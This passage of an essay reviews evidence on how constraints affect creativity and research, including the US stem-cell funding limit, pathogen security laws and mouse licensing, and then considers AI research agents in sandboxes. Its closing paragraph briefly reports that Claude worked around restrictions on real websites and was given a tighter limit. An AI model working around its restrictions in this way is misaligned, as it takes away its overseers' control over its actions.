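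*Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, a meta-analysis of time limits and instructions, found that people's ideas were more original when researchers explicitly told them to be original instead of giving standard instructions. They did not have more ideas or more varied ones. The effect on originality was larger when people had no time limit, much as Moreau and Dahl's designers needed time to benefit from their requirements. An instruction to be original takes no options away, so redirecting people's effort can be enough to make their ideas more original.

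Pooling studies doesn't remove their faults, and research on creativity has had serious ones. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* examined 169 studies on whether training makes people more creative. It found many studies with weak methods and signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Experiments on constraints may not share these problems, but the claim they test is just as appealing, and they often use similar tasks and judges.

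The word "constraint" is also too broad. Two papers use brainstorming to argue for constraints but disagree about whether brainstorming is constrained. Brainstorming groups traditionally follow four rules: withhold criticism, produce many ideas, build on other people's ideas and welcome wild ones. Acar and colleagues count these rules as a constraint and cite studies in which the rules helped. Haught-Tromp describes traditional brainstorming as freedom from constraints and cites studies in which it was largely ineffective.

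Tromp and Glăveanu distinguish focusing constraints, which specify what people should use, from exclusionary constraints, which specify what they should avoid. New Zealand's tourism agency used both when it asked visitors to stop taking clichéd photographs on mountain tops and to photograph places such as wineries instead. Tromp and Glăveanu expect people to see a focusing constraint as a challenge and an exclusionary one as a deterrent, unless they have a lot of creative experience.

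The required noun was a focusing constraint. It excluded every rhyme that didn't mention a vest, but it also gave students somewhere to start, as the vague starting directions did for Wen and colleagues' research agents. A sandbox or a missing tool rules out actions without suggesting which of the remaining ones to try, so the rhyme experiment provides little evidence about the effect of such restrictions.

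### Rhymes and hidden facts

Most of these experiments also differ from scientific discovery in what counts as success. In *Timing is everything*, a typical example, about 300 undergraduates planned a restaurant while the researchers varied the type, number and timing of the constraints. Success didn't require the students to find customers or keep the restaurant open for a year.

Judges in such studies rate how creative an idea is. An original rhyme succeeds if the judges like it, but a theory of why a crop is failing can be original and still be false. A limit that pushes people away from obvious answers improves their novelty ratings, but it can lead a scientist away from the truth when the obvious answer is right.

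Good rhymes are also plentiful. A student who has to use the word "vest" or "frog" still has many to choose from, so almost any restriction on the words leaves some good answers. A restriction may be far more likely to rule out every good answer to a scientific question. If only one experiment can reveal which gene controls the others, a rule that forbids that experiment prevents the discovery.

The time scale also differs. A student can replace a dull rhyme in a minute, while scientists may spend years on a project before they learn that a rule has blocked the best approach, and by then their money may have run out. Scientists whose rules changed while they were working provide better evidence about discovery.

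### The limit on stem-cell funding

In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the US government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used cell lines that already existed. These stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 types of cell in the body. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and scientists needed embryos to create new lines.

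The policy withheld the largest source of funds from the work many scientists considered most promising. It made no experiment illegal, and researchers could still use private or state money for new lines. Most of the existing lines were unsuitable for treating patients because mouse cells had contaminated them.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect on American research. They counted the citations that 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells received each year, assuming that scientists who build on a discovery will cite it. They compared citations by American and foreign scientists.

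This comparison alone would be misleading, since the American share of world science was falling anyway. Furman and colleagues therefore used a second field as a control. RNA interference, a method of silencing genes, had also emerged from an American breakthrough in 1998. It attracted similar excitement, and no new policy restricted it. If $Q$ is the ratio of American to foreign citations, the comparison works roughly like this:

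$$\text{relative output} = \frac{Q_{\text{stem, after}} \,/\, Q_{\text{stem, before}}}{Q_{\text{RNA, after}} \,/\, Q_{\text{RNA, before}}}.$$

Suppose Americans and foreigners initially cite both sets of papers equally often, so every $Q$ is 1. Later, Americans supply 90 citations for every 100 foreign ones in RNA interference, but only 54 in stem cells. The relative output is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6, which means American stem-cell research is 40% below the level expected from RNA interference, the control field. The full model also adjusts for differences between papers, for their age and for the calendar year.

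| Period | Shortfall in American stem-cell research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

The average shortfall for 2002–2007 was 41%, and the paper's abstract gives the overall figure as 35–40%. Relative output was lowest in 2003, at 40%. By 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a difference.

They repeated the analysis with a second control group, the papers printed next to the stem-cell papers in the same journals, and again found a decline and a recovery. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells as the control, only the decline in 2002 and 2003 stood out. That control is probably a poor one, because scientists who could not get money for human embryonic cells could switch to mice. Such a switch shows up as a loss in human embryonic research, although the scientists may still have made discoveries with mice.

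### Who recovered

American stem-cell researchers recovered mainly by working around the limit. At the 25 leading universities, output fell by about 33% on average and then returned almost to the expected level. At other American institutions, it fell by 46% and never fully recovered. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. State funding arrived too late to start the recovery, because the first state grants for research projects came in December 2005.

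Americans could also continue to contribute to research that was hard to fund at home by working with someone in a country with looser rules. Papers by Americans working only with other Americans declined the most. Papers by mixed American and foreign teams fell in 2001 but were not affected afterwards.

The limit therefore constrained some scientists and barely affected others, depending on their money and connections. Furman and colleagues found in interviews that institutions that relied heavily on federal money had the most trouble, while those that could easily raise private funds had less.

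The policy announced in August 2001 can explain little of that year's large drop, because Furman and colleagues allow six months to a year between the start of a project and its publication. After the election of 2000, nobody knew what research the new government would allow, and it had put all stem-cell funding decisions on hold. This uncertainty may have discouraged scientists as much as the eventual rule. The policy was also the first to provide federal grants for this research. The previous government had invited proposals but made no grants, so the new rule was a restriction only compared with what scientists had hoped for.

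Citations show how much follow-up research Americans did, but not how good it was. They also miss research that took an entirely new approach instead of building on the original papers. Because the study compares Americans with foreigners, it can't show how many discoveries were never made and how many were made in other countries instead.

### Anthrax and Ebola

Security rules show more clearly how restrictions can raise the cost of research. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States passed two laws, the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act, that tightened control over microbes that could be used as weapons. Graber explains in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the laws added many procedural steps and restricted who could work with the microbes. At the same time, the government greatly increased research funding.

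In 2010, Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of what happened to research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. *Pathogen Security* gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of funding. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
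|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that the cost of this research had risen two- to fivefold. That range roughly matches the raw figures, but the cost of the control rose too. Dividing by the control's increase gives a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

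Even these smaller figures may overstate the rules' effect. *Pathogen Security* points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider whether the type of research had changed. A study that infects animals in a high-security laboratory costs far more than one that grows bacteria in a dish, and may still produce only one paper. The surge in funding could also have lowered the number of papers per dollar, for example if new laboratories spent heavily on equipment before they had any results. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

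The total number of papers on the restricted microbes rose markedly after the laws took effect. The extra money arrived at the same time as the laws, so the study can't show how many more papers that money would have bought without them. It provides evidence only that scientists produced fewer findings per dollar. The laws also didn't seem to deter new scientists from entering the field, according to Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5–6x More Expensive*.

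Working with foreign partners had been an important way around the stem-cell policy, but it was harder here because the security laws restricted international collaboration (CMU Portugal, *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act have measurable impacts on scientific research*). Private money didn't help either, since the rules applied to the microbes regardless of who funded the work. Scientists could continue their work only by meeting the requirements.

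These requirements accumulate. In laboratories for the most dangerous microbes, staff must follow federal security rules in addition to strict safety procedures. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies then added stricter programmes of their own. Each rule may be a small burden by itself, but a scientist has to satisfy all of them before starting an experiment.

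### Easier access and freer funding

Researchers can also measure a restriction's effect by studying what happens when it is relaxed. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont used its patents to control how scientists used some genetically engineered mice, including mice prone to cancer. Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later made these mice easier for academics to use.

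In a 2016 paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues studied the change by counting citations to the papers that first described each mouse. They compared mice covered by the agreements with engineered mice that were not. Follow-up research on the covered mice increased. Much of the growth came from scientists who took the research in new directions, so easier access increased the variety of the work as well as its amount.

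This result is directly relevant to breadth, which the studies of stem cells and pathogens barely measured. A scientist may accept paperwork and fees for an experiment that is almost certain to work, but not for a speculative one. If so, a small obstacle stops the unusual experiments first, and a count of papers on established topics would miss most of the loss.

In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports scientists for long periods, tolerates early failures and lets them change direction. Ordinary NIH grants have shorter review cycles and require scientists to say in advance what they will deliver. The Howard Hughes scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants, and explored more new topics. They also produced more papers that did poorly,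 as one would expect of people who take more risks.

The cause is harder to establish here. Furman and colleagues use this kind of funding to illustrate a general problem: freedom may lead scientists to take risks, but scientists who like risks may also be the ones who seek or win such funding. Azoulay and colleagues reduced the problem by matching scientists on earlier achievements, but a selection committee may notice promise that doesn't yet show in a publication record. The institute's scientists also received generous and secure support, so the study doesn't separate the effect of freedom to change direction from the effect of the money.

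### From scientists to software

Some of the losses in these studies came from the burden of complying with a restriction rather than from the actions it removed. Fred Gage, a stem cell researcher at the Salk Institute in California, described this burden to The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. To work with the newer cells, a researcher had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Gage was limiting his effort in the field because these requirements took so much time and took resources from other work.

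An AI agent would avoid much of the burden that restrictions place on human scientists. It can fill in a form in seconds, and a developer can copy its working environment to keep two projects separate. It has no career to protect, so it needn't avoid a field because funding might disappear in three years. But the people who decide what the agent works on do have such worries. If a company fears that regulators will soon ban a type of experiment, it may never assign the project.

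The psychological effects may not apply to language models either. Acar and colleagues attribute much of the harm from strict limits to lost motivation, and much of the benefit from moderate limits to the appeal of a challenge, but no one has shown that monitoring reduces a language model's motivation. The explanation based on habit is more likely to apply. Students used clichés when they could write anything, and Yueh-Han and colleagues' research agents similarly used standard methods until a novelty rule excluded them. That rule had mixed results, which is consistent with the difference between pleasing a judge and finding something that works.

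Other burdens depend on the experiment rather than on who designs it. If an agent proposes a test with live anthrax, a cleared person still has to handle the bacterium in a secure laboratory. The agent's speed doesn't shorten that step, so the delay Gwern warned about remains.

The evidence from scientists may therefore overstate how much agents that work mostly on computers would lose, but it may also overstate how easily they would recover. Stem-cell researchers recovered because they could look for other funding and partners, and nobody objected when they found them. An agent in a sandbox usually has no such alternatives. When Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, Anthropic treated this as misbehaviour and responded with a tighter limit. An agent that respects its limits will not work around them, so it will recover a lost line of research only if its developers provide a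 permitted route, such as a person who can approve a new data source or run an experiment for it.
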